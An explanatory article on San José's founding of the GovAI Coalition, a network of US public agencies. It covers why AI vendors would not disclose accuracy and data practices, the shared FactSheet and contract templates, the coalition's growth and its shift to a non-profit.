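# How San José founded the GovAI Coalition of local governments in 2023

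## Why San José could not get answers from AI vendors on its own

The GovAI Coalition is a network of US public agencies that work together on how governments buy and use artificial intelligence. The City of San José, California, which has just under a million residents and calls itself the capital of Silicon Valley, convened it in November 2023. The coalition is unrelated to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation also known as GovAI. It has since grown to more than 600 public-sector organisations, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI companies tell governments about their products. Members share template policies, contract terms and a standard form on which companies describe their AI systems.

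The GovAI Coalition grew out of San José's trouble buying AI products. Some companies that wanted to sell to the city would not answer basic questions from its staff.

### How a city buys software

Procurement is how a public agency chooses and buys goods or services. It usually starts when a department needs something, such as a chatbot to answer residents' questions. The agency may then publish a request for proposals (RFP), which states its requirements and invites companies to bid. If only one company can supply the product, the agency can skip the competition and make a "sole-source" purchase (Polsky and Doty, 2024, *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*). Either way, the agency then signs a contract with the company, or vendor.

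For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven unnamed US cities about how this works in practice. One procurement specialist showed them a past bid. Ten colleagues had each scored every proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three finalists for a live demonstration. Technology staff usually review the product at some point too. Some cities require their approval before a purchase, but in others departments can ignore their advice or not consult them at all.

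According to those interviews, cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, so reviewers mostly could not try the product and had to rely on what the vendor told them. Much of the AI in city offices also never went through competitive bidding. Employees bought cheap subscriptions on a city purchasing card, signed up for free tools, accepted donated software, or "piggybacked" on a contract that another government had already negotiated. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI now enters government in these ways, which means that tough questions in an RFP apply to only a minority of purchases.

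A reviewer who gets to question a vendor needs to know, at a minimum, how often the system is wrong. The reviewer also needs to know how the vendor tested it, because a model tested on its own training data will seem more accurate than it is. Error rates for different groups of people matter too, since a good average can hide bad service to a minority. The reviewer also needs to know what data the system collects about residents, who can see it, how long the company keeps it, and whether the company will train future models on it.

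San José had put most of these questions in writing before the coalition existed. City staff adapted the *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems*, a questionnaire, from an IBM research project, and it later became the model for the coalition's own form. The city used it to ask for training data, test data, inputs and outputs, and numerical performance measures such as false positive rates. It also asked when the system performed poorly and whether anyone had tested it for bias by race or gender. A separate privacy review covered data retention and sharing.

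One completed example gives a sense of what the answers are for. San José uses a Google translation system, further trained on the city's own sentence pairs, so that residents can file requests with its 311 helpline in Spanish or Vietnamese. The City of San José's *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems* for that product lists BLEU scores, a standard measure of how closely machine output matches human translations:

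| Direction | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 74.37 |
| Spanish to English | 67.38 |
| English to Spanish | 57.70 |
| Vietnamese to English | 34.13 |

On Google's rough scale, a score over 60 often means a translation better than a human's, and 30 to 40 means an understandable to good one. Google discourages comparing scores across languages, so the gap is more a warning sign than a measurement. The city's reviewer approved the system, reasoning that staff could correct bad translations and that the worst consequence was a lost service request. The reviewer also told the city to improve the Vietnamese-to-English direction, a recommendation nobody could have made without the four scores. The form was incomplete even though the vendor cooperated. In the section on the conditions in which the system works best, whoever filled it in wrote that there was no specific documentation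 and then inferred an answer.

### A privacy office of three

Staff in San José's Digital Privacy Office asked these questions. According to the City of San José's *San José Digital Privacy and AI Manual* (2023), the city council approved a privacy policy in December 2020, and the city founded the office in October 2021 to carry it out. Vice's *The ‘Capital of Silicon Valley’ Is Ignoring Its Privacy Experts* (2022) reported that the privacy team had three people and the cybersecurity team had six. The city's previous privacy analyst had left in July 2020, so the job seems to have been vacant for more than a year. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University, a former member of the city's privacy taskforce, told Vice that any city adding data-collection tools also had to add enough privacy and security staff to assess each proposed purchase.

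Albert Gehami took over as privacy officer in October 2021. He had been the city's first data scientist, working on emergency vehicle response and on where to spend money for youth programmes, and had also been a consultant at Boston Consulting Group, according to IEEE.tv's *Albert Gehami*. In an interview for *Ask the Experts*, a blog by the software vendor UrbanLogiq, he recalled spending 80 to 90 per cent of his data science time cleaning data. That background probably helps explain why his office also wanted to know whether a model worked, when a privacy lawyer might have asked only who held the data.

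In 2023 the office added an algorithmic review to its existing privacy review. The procedure has seven steps. A department proposes a purchase, and the office sorts it by risk, based on whether the people affected can opt out and how badly the system could hurt them. Riskier systems go on to an assessment, for which the department fills in an impact form and the vendor fills in the questionnaire. The remaining steps are public engagement where the project warrants it, a final decision, publication of the paperwork in an online register, and monitoring. Predictive policing, licence plate readers and any algorithm that costs more than $250,000 a year require the full review, while a search bar does not.

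The city's process depended on vendors for its most technical part, and San José's own staff could do little to fill in what vendors left out. The city graded itself from one to four on the 72 items of a voluntary federal framework for AI risk. It averaged 2.3 to 2.8 in three of the four categories and 1.7 in the fourth, which covers measuring and testing. Staff attributed the low score partly to the fact that many items in that category are about building models, while the city buys most of its AI. But they also said they still had to set up testing for robustness and for performance that drifts over time.

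### The 2023 guidelines for generative AI

Meanwhile, city employees had started using ChatGPT. San José responded with rules for its staff, first released on 20 July 2023. The change log in the city's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2023) gives that date, as does the April 2025 edition, though some accounts say August. The confusion may come from press coverage. San José Spotlight reported that the city had released the guidelines "on Monday", but 20 July was a Thursday, so the public announcement apparently came at least a few days later.

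The main rules were plain enough:

- Enter nothing into a generative AI tool that the public should not see, because the company may keep it and residents can request it under California's public records law.
- Check the output against several sources.
- Say when a substantial part of a text came from AI, and log the use on a city form.
- Keep a separate account for city work.
- Come back to the guidelines every quarter, since they will change.

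Cities Today listed several uses that the city prohibited, including evaluating a person or a bid and translating between languages. Gehami told StateScoop (*San Jose, Calif., publishes generative AI guidelines*) that privacy officers in many cities had been "voluntold" to take on AI because their jobs already involved thinking about what happens to data.

The guidelines set rules for employees and put no demands on vendors. They show how little say the city had over the tools its staff were starting to use. As of the September 2023 edition, San José still had no agreement with the makers of ChatGPT or Bing AI, and no request for proposals through which to question them. The guidelines made any employee who clicked "accept" responsible for complying with the company's terms.

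In *Cities Co-Creating the Future of AI* (2024), an interview in the magazine of the Bay Area urban policy group SPUR, Gehami said the city was surprised when people from across the country began writing to ask whether they could use its guidelines. They wrote to him, his colleague Leila Doty and the city's chief information officer, Khaled Tawfik. San José began talking with some of them, including San Antonio and the Colorado Department of Revenue, and they found that they were looking at the same AI systems and asking many of the same questions.

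### What vendors would not disclose

In March 2024, Gehami told StateScoop (*San Jose, Calif., forms nationwide government AI coalition*) that when his office sent vendors its list of questions, the replies ran "from being incredibly helpful to radio silence". He told CalMatters, a California news organisation, the same month that he kept meeting companies that called information about their AI tools proprietary while trying to sell those tools to public agencies. He said an agency first has to know how accurate a tool is and how well it performs for people from different demographic groups. The GovAI Coalition adds, on its *Government AI Coalition* page about its founding, that vendors were hesitant about privacy and data use.

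All three accounts come from San José or the coalition it leads, and none names a company or counts the refusals. The seven-city study is the best evidence that the problem was real and extended beyond one office. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often cited intellectual property when refusing basic requests, such as to break accuracy down by demographic group, to say whether training data included copyrighted material, or to say whether they would train on the city's data. Some vendors cooperated. One disclosed where its autonomous drones performed poorly, and the city wrote its usage policy around that. But the researchers heard many more stories of vendors refusing. The study doesn't name the cities, so San José could be one of the seven. Its sample also leans towards large cities.

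Polsky and Doty describe the clearest case. An agency buying AI translation software through a competitive bid had to compare the bidders' systems, but one vendor said it could not share its accuracy figure because the figure was proprietary. Polsky and Doty do not name the agency or say that it was San José, although Doty is the San José analyst mentioned above. The case is also separate from that of the Google system, whose scores San José had.

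Vendors have understandable reasons for their silence, but that silence makes it hard to choose between two translation systems. A company has an obvious interest in hiding its model's internal workings or training data, since a rival could copy them. An accuracy score reveals much less, but it can lose the company a sale, perhaps unfairly. Johnson and colleagues point out that there are no standard test sets for public-sector uses, so each vendor reports results on its own data and the results aren't comparable. A careful vendor with a hard test could look worse than a careless one with an easy test. Kuehnert and colleagues, who interviewed nine people on the vendor side, found that legal risk, competitive pressure and uncertainty about how readers would interpret an answer made companies reluctant to share detail, and that companies saw little reward for sharing it.

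Some city staff also did not know what to ask vendors or how to judge the answers. A privacy specialist in the seven-city study wondered what her department was supposed to do with a performance statistic, since nobody could tell her what counted as good. One city's team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

### Two accounts of the origin

Gehami has given two explanations of the coalition's origin. He told StateScoop that the vendors' mixed replies were the "inciting incident", but he told SPUR that it started with Doty's insistence on thinking about AI governance, followed by the flood of interest in the guidelines. He hardly mentioned vendors to SPUR.

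The documents suggest that vendor resistance and the city's guidelines both contributed to the coalition, in different ways. San José's manual already required the vendor questionnaire on 3 July 2023, more than two weeks before the guidelines came out, so the city was at least prepared to ask vendors hard questions before other agencies began to call. Vendor resistance gave the office a reason to want partners, and the guidelines attracted people in other governments who cared about the same thing. The coalition's own account connects the two, with San José staff taking their complaint about vendors to colleagues elsewhere and hearing the same complaint from them. The sources may also differ in emphasis because the SPUR interviewer opened by asking about policy for employees. No source dates the first vendor refusal, so this order of events is only a reasonable inference.

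### What one city could do

San José could have bought AI systems without getting answers from vendors, as plenty of other cities did. Johnson and colleagues found that many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards, often because the people reviewing the AI had no power to stop the sale. A city can try to make up for this by testing the system itself afterwards, as one department did with a gunshot detector whose maker shared no evaluations. But San José had rated itself low on the skills this requires. By then the city has also signed a contract, and the Federation of American Scientists has noted that some government contracts run for a decade or more.

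San José could refuse to buy a product, but according to the city's manual, the office will "rarely ever" reject a project. Staff do state in the city's *Digital Privacy Precedent*, a list of past decisions, that they have rejected some technologies outright. An official in another city in the seven-city study also turned down a vendor that called basic performance information proprietary, because her city's policy did not accept that answer. But refusing is difficult, because if San José turns down a translation tool, its Vietnamese speakers go without, while the vendor loses only one customer. Refusing is even harder when the AI arrives as a new feature in software the city already depends on. Employees in several cities said they had struggled to switch such features off.

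*The Power of the Collective Purse* (Sharma and Adler, 2024) describes the conventional view that a local government acting alone lacks the bargaining power to make AI vendors comply. It reports that the coalition's members did struggle at first when each tried on its own to get vendors to complete the questionnaire. Gehami had reached much the same view from his own correspondence. "We realized we can't do this alone," he told StateScoop. San José looked for other buyers with the same questions, and in the first week of November 2023 it proposed working together to about 50 other agencies.

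## Who founded the coalition and how the work was organised

Before the first meeting, San José had talked informally with seven other governments, which Gehami listed for SPUR: San Antonio and Austin in Texas, the Colorado Department of Revenue, the separate city and county governments of San Diego, Cleveland, and TriMet, the transit agency for Oregon's Portland area. Besides their trouble with vendors, these agencies were trying to work out how to govern AI at all, Doty told a National Academies webinar (Frueh, 2025, *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI*).

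The coalition first met in the first week of November 2023, on a video call with about 50 agencies, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. An earlier Government Technology article described "50 people on a Zoom call". Both could be true if most agencies sent one person, but none of the accounts gives the exact day or an attendance list. Links in the January 2024 meeting slides lead to a San José file-sharing site labelled "Collaborative City AI Procurement docs", so the project may well have started with a focus on buying AI and widened its mission later.

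### Why some accounts speak of nine partners

San José said when it announced the coalition in March 2024 that it was leading the effort with other agencies. MeriTalk SLG, a news site about state and local government technology, named nine: Austin, Cleveland, Long Beach, San Antonio, the City of San Diego, San Diego County, St. Paul, Colorado's Department of Revenue and TriMet. SPUR later wrote that San José had launched the coalition with nine other agencies, which seems to leave out about 40 of the agencies on the November call.

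The likely explanation is in the list of people who ran the coalition's five working groups. The chairs' names appear in slides that the GovAI Coalition showed on 25 January 2024 and in the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), which came out in March:

| Working group | Chairs |
|---|---|
| Policy | Emily Royall (San Antonio), Anthony Fisher (Colorado Department of Revenue) |
| Vendor agreement | Ethan Benatan (TriMet), Ryan Kurtzman (Long Beach) |
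| Incident response | Jonathan Behnke (City of San Diego) |
| Use cases | Jaime Wascalus (St. Paul), Jiri Rutner (San Diego County), Omar Naseef (Austin) |
| Vendor registry | Roy Fernando (Cleveland), Jiri Rutner (San Diego County) |

The nine chairs came from the nine partner agencies, one from each. So "partner" seems to have meant an agency that led part of the drafting, although San José never stated the rule. Seven of the nine had been in the informal talks. Gehami did not mention the other two, Long Beach and St. Paul, to SPUR, and they may have volunteered only after the November call.

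Other agencies also had some claim to be founders. Staff from Chicago, Kansas City, DeKalb County in Georgia and several other places sat on working groups during those first months, but their employers were not listed as partners in the announcement. In a notice on 15 March 2024, two days after the public launch, the City of Tucson (2024) called itself an "early contributing member" and also said it had "recently joined". No one from Tucson is on the guide's list of working-group members, though the list is incomplete, according to the guide. Without a record of who was on the first call, nobody outside the coalition can check whether an agency was there from the start.

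The partners kept most of the leadership positions as the coalition grew. In late May 2024, when it had more than 250 agencies, every committee chair worked for San José or one of the nine original partners. The coalition's website lists a board of eight agencies, chaired by San José. Six of the other seven are original partners, and the seventh is Bellevue, Washington. This may simply reflect who was willing to do the work. Any government member could stand for the board, and only governments could vote in its elections.

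### The San José team

The March guide includes thanks to five San José employees for having "facilitated" the coalition's work: Tawfik, Gehami, Doty, Matthew Jacquez and Angela Zhao. It does not specify what each person did. The best evidence of this comes from slides that the GovAI Coalition showed on 29 May 2024, after committees had replaced the working groups.

Tawfik, the chief information officer, ran the department that hosted the coalition, and he became chair of the coalition's board. In public remarks quoted by MeriTalk SLG, he argued that every city might be using the same AI models, so cities needed a coalition to "consolidate our intention and influence on the global AI developers".

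Gehami, the privacy officer, seems to have run the general meetings. Tawfik told StateScoop that so many people tried to join one that Gehami's laptop crashed. By May 2024, Gehami was also co-chairing and facilitating the committee that helped agencies adopt the coalition's templates.

Gehami credits the first push to Doty, who was the city's privacy and AI analyst. In May 2024 she was facilitating three of the six committees (policy, external affairs and cooperative purchasing), more than anyone else on the team. Tawfik and Gehami gave most of the early interviews, so press coverage probably understates her role.

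The January slides listed three contacts: Jacquez, Gehami and Doty. By May, Jacquez was facilitating the committee that ran the registry of vendors' AI systems. Zhao facilitated the use cases committee. Her title was Privacy and AI Fellow, according to slides the coalition showed on 26 June 2024. Rutner, who had chaired two working groups for San Diego County, was by then working for San José and co-chairing two committees.

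### How Phase 1 worked

The organisers called the first four months Phase 1 and let only government agencies take part. The January slides state this rule but don't explain it. One possible reason is that a vendor that helps write a government's purchasing requirements risks disqualification when it bids. The GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* still bars companies from activities that may involve procurement. Keeping companies out also let agencies speak freely about vendors that had refused to answer their questions.

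All the coalition's members worked on the AI FactSheet, the standard form for vendors, because everything else depended on it. Each of the five working groups wrote its own document, such as a contract addendum or a plan for responding to AI failures.

On 25 January 2024 the groups brought their drafts to the full coalition, which by then had 140 agencies. Members had time in the meeting to read and discuss the FactSheet. Four groups presented their work, while the policy group planned to share its draft outside the meeting. San José also showed an outline of an open letter and shared a link to a feedback form. Some of the material was still rough, and the registry group's flow chart included notes to its authors, including a question about whether a new version of a product would need a new FactSheet.

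The groups then had February to revise the documents, and the coalition planned to vote on them and the open letter on 29 February. It published them on 13 March, so members presumably approved them, but neither the slides nor the guide gives a tally or shows whether each agency or each person had one vote.

By its own count, the coalition produced seven deliverables in four months, which is fast for a group of governments. Existing material helped. San José already had a vendor questionnaire, and the incident response group adapted guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. The chairs and members also put in "hundreds of hours outside of their normal jobs", according to the guide.

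Most of the 280 people registered in January had only five weeks to comment on a stack of policy and legal documents while doing their regular jobs. The drafts had to go to the whole membership for review, but it is hard to tell how much members changed them.

### How many members the coalition has

The coalition had almost tripled in size before it went public. It then opened to universities, non-profit groups and companies, though the counts below mainly cover government agencies and their employees. In StateTech's *San Jose Approves Its First AI Budget Allocation* (2024), Chelsea Palacio, a spokesperson for San José's technology department, predicted that the coalition would reach a thousand agencies by the end of 2024. It had about 550 at its first summit late that year, and in April 2026 it was still reporting a figure in the 900s.

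| Date | Agencies | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of November 2023 | about 50 | about 50 | GovAI Coalition; Government Technology |
| 25 January 2024 | 140 | 280 | GovAI Coalition |
| March 2024, at the launch | over 150 | over 400 | GovAI Coalition |
| March 2024, about a week later | 200 | over 500 | StateScoop |
| 23 April 2024 | over 250 | over 600 | GovAI Coalition |
| Late June 2024 | over 300 | over 600 | StateTech |
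| Autumn 2024 | over 300 | over 800 | SPUR |
| Late 2024, first summit | about 550 | about 1,700 | Government Technology |
| August 2025 | over 850 | over 2,500 | GovAI Coalition |
| April 2026 | over 900 | over 3,000 | Government Technology |

Nearly all of these numbers come from the coalition or from San José, and they measure sign-ups. An agency joins when someone fills in a registration form. Joining is free and creates no obligations.

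The coalition's public list, with "over 600" agencies, is also shorter than its headline count. The figure of 600 in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues may have come from this list. The word "publicly" in the list's heading suggests that some members prefer not to appear, which would explain part of the gap. The list includes Milwaukee and some other places twice, Los Angeles County six times (once as the county and five times as separate departments), and a few universities. The number of distinct governments must therefore be lower than the number of "agencies", though still in the hundreds.

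The March 2024 guide says that members represented 100 million Americans, but it does not explain whether the coalition counted people twice when both their city and their county were members, as in San Diego.

### A city department as host

San José ran the coalition from its own technology department, using its own staff, website and file storage. The main advantage was speed, because nobody had to set up an organisation first. When San José later decided to turn the coalition into a non-profit, Tawfik estimated that getting tax-exempt status would take about nine months, more than twice as long as Phase 1. If the organisers had insisted on a separate legal body in November 2023, they might still have been waiting for that status in the summer of 2024.

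San José also had credibility with other cities that a consultancy or software company would have lacked, because it bought the same kinds of products as the agencies it was inviting and had already published its own rules and questionnaires. Gehami described the coalition as "by government, for government", which was literally true during Phase 1.

The coalition's weakness was its dependence on a small team in San José's city hall and volunteers elsewhere. The organisers saw this early. In their January 2024 slides, they proposed a funding committee to apply for joint grants, which could pay for a conference, a registry platform or a "dedicated resource", but the committee structure they presented in May did not include one. In summer 2024 the San José council approved its first budget allocation for AI. Palacio told StateTech that it would let the city keep leading the coalition "with the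 founding agencies", but StateTech did not report the amount. The arrangement had hardly changed by August 2025, when the coalition had more than 850 agencies and its slides still showed the San José team in charge of operations.

That left a national network exposed to one city's finances. San José faced a $56 million budget deficit by April 2026 and had imposed a targeted hiring freeze in late 2025, according to Macasero in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*. Residents could fairly ask why their taxes should pay for template policies in Ohio. The coalition's work has informed San José's own AI pilots, but hundreds of agencies that contribute no staff have also benefited.

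A memo to the council also said that other philanthropic organisations were interested but reluctant to give while the coalition remained government-backed, San José Spotlight reported. The memo was written to support the change, and it is the only evidence of this reluctance. The Packard Foundation had already funded the city-run coalition. Its *City of San Jose* grant record shows $150,000 for the coalition in 2025, as "core support" for 12 months. Behnke, who had chaired the incident response group and now sat on the board, told San José Spotlight that the coalition ran on "very dedicated volunteers" and that a non-profit could employ people to do the work.

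### The move to a non-profit

On 7 April 2026 the San José council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit. According to the agenda text in tldrgov's *City Council* (2026), the resolution authorised the city manager to set up the corporation and to spend the Packard grant on forming it and obtaining non-profit status. Government Technology, which hosts the coalition's annual summit and so has a stake in its success, reported that the change would add no cost to the city's general fund.

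The new board will still consist of government officials, but they will serve as individuals, and no city, including San José, will have a reserved seat. The board will choose an executive director to run the organisation day to day. Macasero reported that the coalition plans to raise money from grants, paid events, training and private-sector sponsorship.

San José is formally giving up its guaranteed place, but its chief innovation officer, Stephen Caines, told Government Technology that the city would "continue to lead and shape" the coalition. It may well do so for some time, since Tawfik is to remain chair through the transition and his department holds much of the organisation's experience.

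Sponsorship is the riskier part of the plan. San José convened the coalition because vendors would not answer questions, and Phase 1 excluded them. If AI companies start to pay for the coalition's events, its staff will have a reason to be lenient with them. The all-government board offers some protection against that, as does the rule barring companies from procurement work, if the non-profit retains it.

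In September 2026 the transition was still under way. The coalition had become a fiscally sponsored project of the Hopewell Fund, according to Industry Insider — California's *GovAI Coalition Looks to Fill New Top Leadership Spot*. In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives and manages donations for a project that does not yet have its own tax-exempt status. The coalition was advertising for its first executive director, and Tawfik was still chairing the board. The nine months he had estimated run until early January 2027. He has promised further news at the coalition's December summit, according to Andrews (2026) in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*. The summit opens in San José on 9 December 2026.

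## What the coalition asked of vendors and whether pooled demand gave it leverage

On its website, the GovAI Coalition commits to five things: using AI for social good, governing it ethically and without discrimination, promoting vendor accountability, improving government services, and sharing knowledge between agencies. Agencies can do most of this themselves, but vendor accountability, the problem San José started with, also depends on what companies are willing to do.

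The coalition's open letter of March 2024 had separate messages for three audiences. According to an outline that the GovAI Coalition (2024) showed its members that January, they would promise the public to use AI responsibly, "demand greater accountability" from vendors, and urge policymakers to adopt the coalition's templates or similar ones. The published letter's demand of vendors was fairly moderate. As Kuehnert and colleagues describe it, agencies wanted evidence that a system "fits our needs and is safe to implement" without asking for enough detail to reproduce it, so a vendor could comply without handing its model to a rival.

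### Three documents for vendors

The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* is a form with 23 entries, which the vendor fills in with free text. Seventeen entries cover the product and largely repeat the questions in San José's earlier questionnaire. The other six cover monitoring, bias management, independent studies, ways to report problems, accessibility for disabled people, and the company's responsible AI strategy. Vendors have to answer some pointed questions, such as whether they obtained all their training data legally and what makes errors more likely.

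The form lets vendors choose their own performance measure and has no entry for how long they keep residents' data. The GovAI Coalition treated privacy separately and referred agencies to a sample privacy addendum in its March 2024 guide. The form also shows signs of haste. Two questions still mention "the City of San José", and in the sample answers a fictitious company selling an audio classifier offers reports on "transit performance".

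The Vendor Agreement gives the FactSheet legal force. An agency attaches it to a contract, and the vendor must then submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date. The January draft had a part on risk mitigation, followed by eleven headings of requirements for contractors:

- review
- performance
- algorithmic bias
- human oversight
- explainability
- notice
- incident response
- process
- ongoing monitoring
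- training
- auditing

In March the coalition described ten provisions and named five of them (performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing), so the working group had apparently dropped or merged a heading. Polsky and Doty add that a vendor must explain how its system produces outputs and show that it manages bias effectively.

The Vendor Registry collects completed FactSheets so that agencies can compare products. The organisers also wanted agencies to post their experiences with each vendor there. The original sign-up form, the GovAI Coalition's *General Vendor Information*, contained a pledge to complete and maintain a FactSheet for every AI system the company meant to sell to governments. A pledge is much weaker than a contract. Kuehnert and colleagues also found that the coalition mainly checked whether a FactSheet was complete and left each agency to judge the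 answers.

An agency that adopts the coalition's AI Policy template commits to requiring both the FactSheet and the Vendor Agreement. The remaining templates are a manual for carrying out that policy, a plan for responding to AI failures, and a form for describing AI projects to other agencies.

### Buying translation software

Suppose a city wants software to translate its notices into Vietnamese. The steps below follow the coalition's guide. The guide does not cover refusals, so the last column lists options an agency would ordinarily have.

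| Step | What the vendor supplies | What the agency can do if the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff browse the Registry | A FactSheet, voluntarily | Look at other vendors |
| The city publishes an RFP with the Vendor Agreement attached | Nothing yet, but it now knows the terms | Nothing yet |
| Companies bid | A completed FactSheet, ideally with an accuracy score for each language pair | Reject the bid if the RFP made the form mandatory; otherwise mark it down or ask for a test |
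| The city's AI reviewer checks the FactSheet | Answers to follow-up questions | Advise against the purchase |
| The city and the winner sign a contract | Agreement to the vendor terms | Soften a clause, turn to the next bidder, or cancel |
| The city uses the software | An updated FactSheet and cooperation with audits | Use the remedies in the main contract and warn other agencies |

A city has the most leverage while vendors are still competing for the contract. Polsky and Doty recount that a translation vendor called its accuracy figure proprietary. Sending that vendor a blank FactSheet would not by itself have produced the number, but an agency that had required bidders to complete the form could have rejected the bid under a rule every competitor knew in advance.

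Even if all the bidders answer in full, they may report scores on different texts. A city could instead run every bidder's system on the same sample from a translation database that the coalition later produced. In its August 2025 slides, the GovAI Coalition (2025) lists about 26,900 translation pairs in 15 languages, contributed by nine agencies. However, San José publishes the data, so a vendor may already have trained on it.

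Once the city has signed, its options depend heavily on the rest of the contract. None of the headings in the January draft covers penalties or termination. The AI Now Institute's *Attach Strong Conditions to Government Procurement of AI Technology* recommends that failure to meet procurement conditions be grounds for rejecting or voiding a contract. But the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, which includes the coalition's template in a list of model clauses, warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

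### The argument for leverage

The coalition's organisers thought vendors would find it harder to refuse many agencies than one. In slides for a meeting on 7 December 2023, the GovAI Coalition (2023) counted over 100 agencies and added, "Together we have leverage". Gehami, Polsky and Doty later filled in the reasoning, which comes down to four claims:

1. No single agency is large enough to influence AI companies.
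2. Companies prefer to sell the same product in every jurisdiction.
3. State and local agencies are a large market.
4. If many agencies set the same terms, companies will therefore disclose more.

Gehami told SPUR that no one agency was large enough to influence the conversation about AI's future. That is easier to believe of Google or OpenAI than of the companies that joined the Registry first. In slides apparently from June 2024, the GovAI Coalition celebrated 13 "vendors practicing transparency", among them Citibot, City Detect and CivCheck, and none was a large AI developer. Eight of the nine people on the vendor side whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worked for companies with at most 50 staff. San José may have had some leverage over such companies by itself, because a city its size would be a valuable customer.

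Polsky and Doty argue that companies do not want to build one AI system for California and a different one for Texas. This is plausible for the software, but a company can sell two cities the same product and tell only one of them its error rates. The argument works better for paperwork, because a vendor that fills in one FactSheet for many customers avoids answering a different questionnaire for each. That is a good reason to prefer a common form, but not much of a reason to fill it in candidly.

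To show the market's size, Sharma and Adler note that state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on procurement in 2019, against $586 billion for the federal government. But the $1.3 trillion covers everything they bought. For AI, the article cites worldwide "smart city" revenues of $693 million in 2023, which investors expected to reach $6.5 billion in 2032. Those sums are very small for Google, though large for a company that sells only to cities. Sharma and Adler concede that large technology companies may still have more bargaining power than the governments they sell to.

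Those large companies also limit what small vendors can disclose. Vendors whose products run on models such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they often could not describe the training data because they had no access to that information. In those cases, pressure on the small vendor cannot produce the disclosure.

### Sharing a form and buying together

Common terms can change what vendors disclose only if agencies impose them, and the coalition cannot make its members do so. In December 2023, it planned to settle the FactSheet by a majority vote of the members present, then state publicly that members expected it from vendors. Each agency could choose whether to adopt it formally.

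Agencies can also edit the templates. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems* opens with the same entries as the coalition's form, but its introduction omits the statement that vendors' answers will go into the shared registry. The county can still learn what it needs from a vendor, but other agencies may never see the answers.

Coalition members agree on what to ask of vendors but mostly buy separately, so a vendor that refuses Long Beach can still sell to Cleveland. Sharma and Adler compare the coalition to a trade union engaged in collective bargaining, but this overstates its leverage because it has no equivalent of a strike.

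The organisers' best response was cooperative purchasing, in which agencies buy through one another's contracts. They made it a goal for the coalition's second phase and set up a committee to work on it. In written answers, apparently from the public meeting in March 2024, the GovAI Coalition said that even a city that had already chosen an AI system could bring it to the committee as the possible basis for a shared agreement. The coalition later opened a contract repository, Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub*, where agencies can look for contracts to reuse.

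A shared contract is stronger than a shared form because its clauses bind the vendor in each purchase made under it. Its gaps carry over too. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, found that more than four in five state AI contracts in one national dataset came through a single cooperative programme. They also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah:

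| Type of provision | Share |
|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | 77% |
| Transparency, such as audit rights | 5.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% |

The last row works out to about 90 provisions, or fewer than one for every two contracts. Kim and Kesari studied state contracts in general and don't identify any that used the coalition's template, so these figures can't show whether the template works, but they do show how much a standard clause on bias could add if agencies used it. Counting provisions is a rough measure, though, since one strong audit clause may be worth more than several vague promises.

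The leverage from a shared purchase also depends on when cities commit to it. If ten cities commit to buying before one of them negotiates, the vendor risks losing ten customers. Cities that join after the contract is signed save time but have no part in setting its terms, and the coalition's hub of existing contracts mainly helps with this kind of purchase.

Some agencies doubted that they could legally vet vendors. Someone from Portland, Oregon, said at the public meeting that the city's procurement team thought the practice could break state laws on transparency and fairness to vendors. The organisers replied that they had heard everything from "this is necessary" to "this cannot be done", and that the answer depended on what an agency asked and how it got the information. An RFP that puts the same questions to all bidders is presumably safer than vetting vendors privately beforehand.

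### Letting vendors in

When the coalition opened to companies in March 2024, it explained in its guide that AI governance takes place in a larger economy and had to involve every sector. The coalition also needed vendors to fill in the form, or the Registry would stay empty. Companies joined through the Registry's sign-up form, so the coalition could offer them access to hundreds of potential customers in return for disclosure. More than 50 vendors had joined by late June 2024, according to StateTech.

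Companies could attend general meetings and some working group meetings, but they could not join the board or take part in its elections. Sharma and Adler report that vendors mostly listened and were not allowed to market their products. Vendors also commented on proposed requirements and corrected mistakes about the technology.

That feedback can make a requirement more workable, but it also gives companies a chance to argue for a weaker one. Only governments can vote, which limits this influence but doesn't remove it. When someone at the public meeting asked how the coalition would guard against conflicts of interest, the organisers said that it reported its work publicly and that government practitioners led it, but they didn't describe any specific check. By August 2025 the coalition was advertising "exciting demos co-presented by agencies and vendors", which sounds like marketing.

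### Targets and results

The coalition set itself public targets in March 2024, and its later figures allow a rough comparison:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 FactSheets by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025 | More than 50 in August 2025 |
| 100 agencies with policies or practices based on the templates by March 2025 | More than 100 had adopted materials or were in the process by autumn 2024, according to Gehami |
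| 30 descriptions of AI uses by September 2024 and 45 by March 2025 | More than 50 in August 2025 |
| A trial version of a new Registry platform by March 2025 | Available by August 2025 |
| Second versions of the templates by March 2025 | Updated templates available by August 2025 |
| A conference by March 2025 | Held in late 2024 |

The coalition did reasonably well on work that agencies could do themselves, though some of it may have come late. It fell far short on FactSheets, which had to come from vendors. The adoption target is hard to judge because Gehami grouped agencies that were still working on adoption with those that had finished. In August 2025 the coalition reported that members had created policies from its templates but gave no number.

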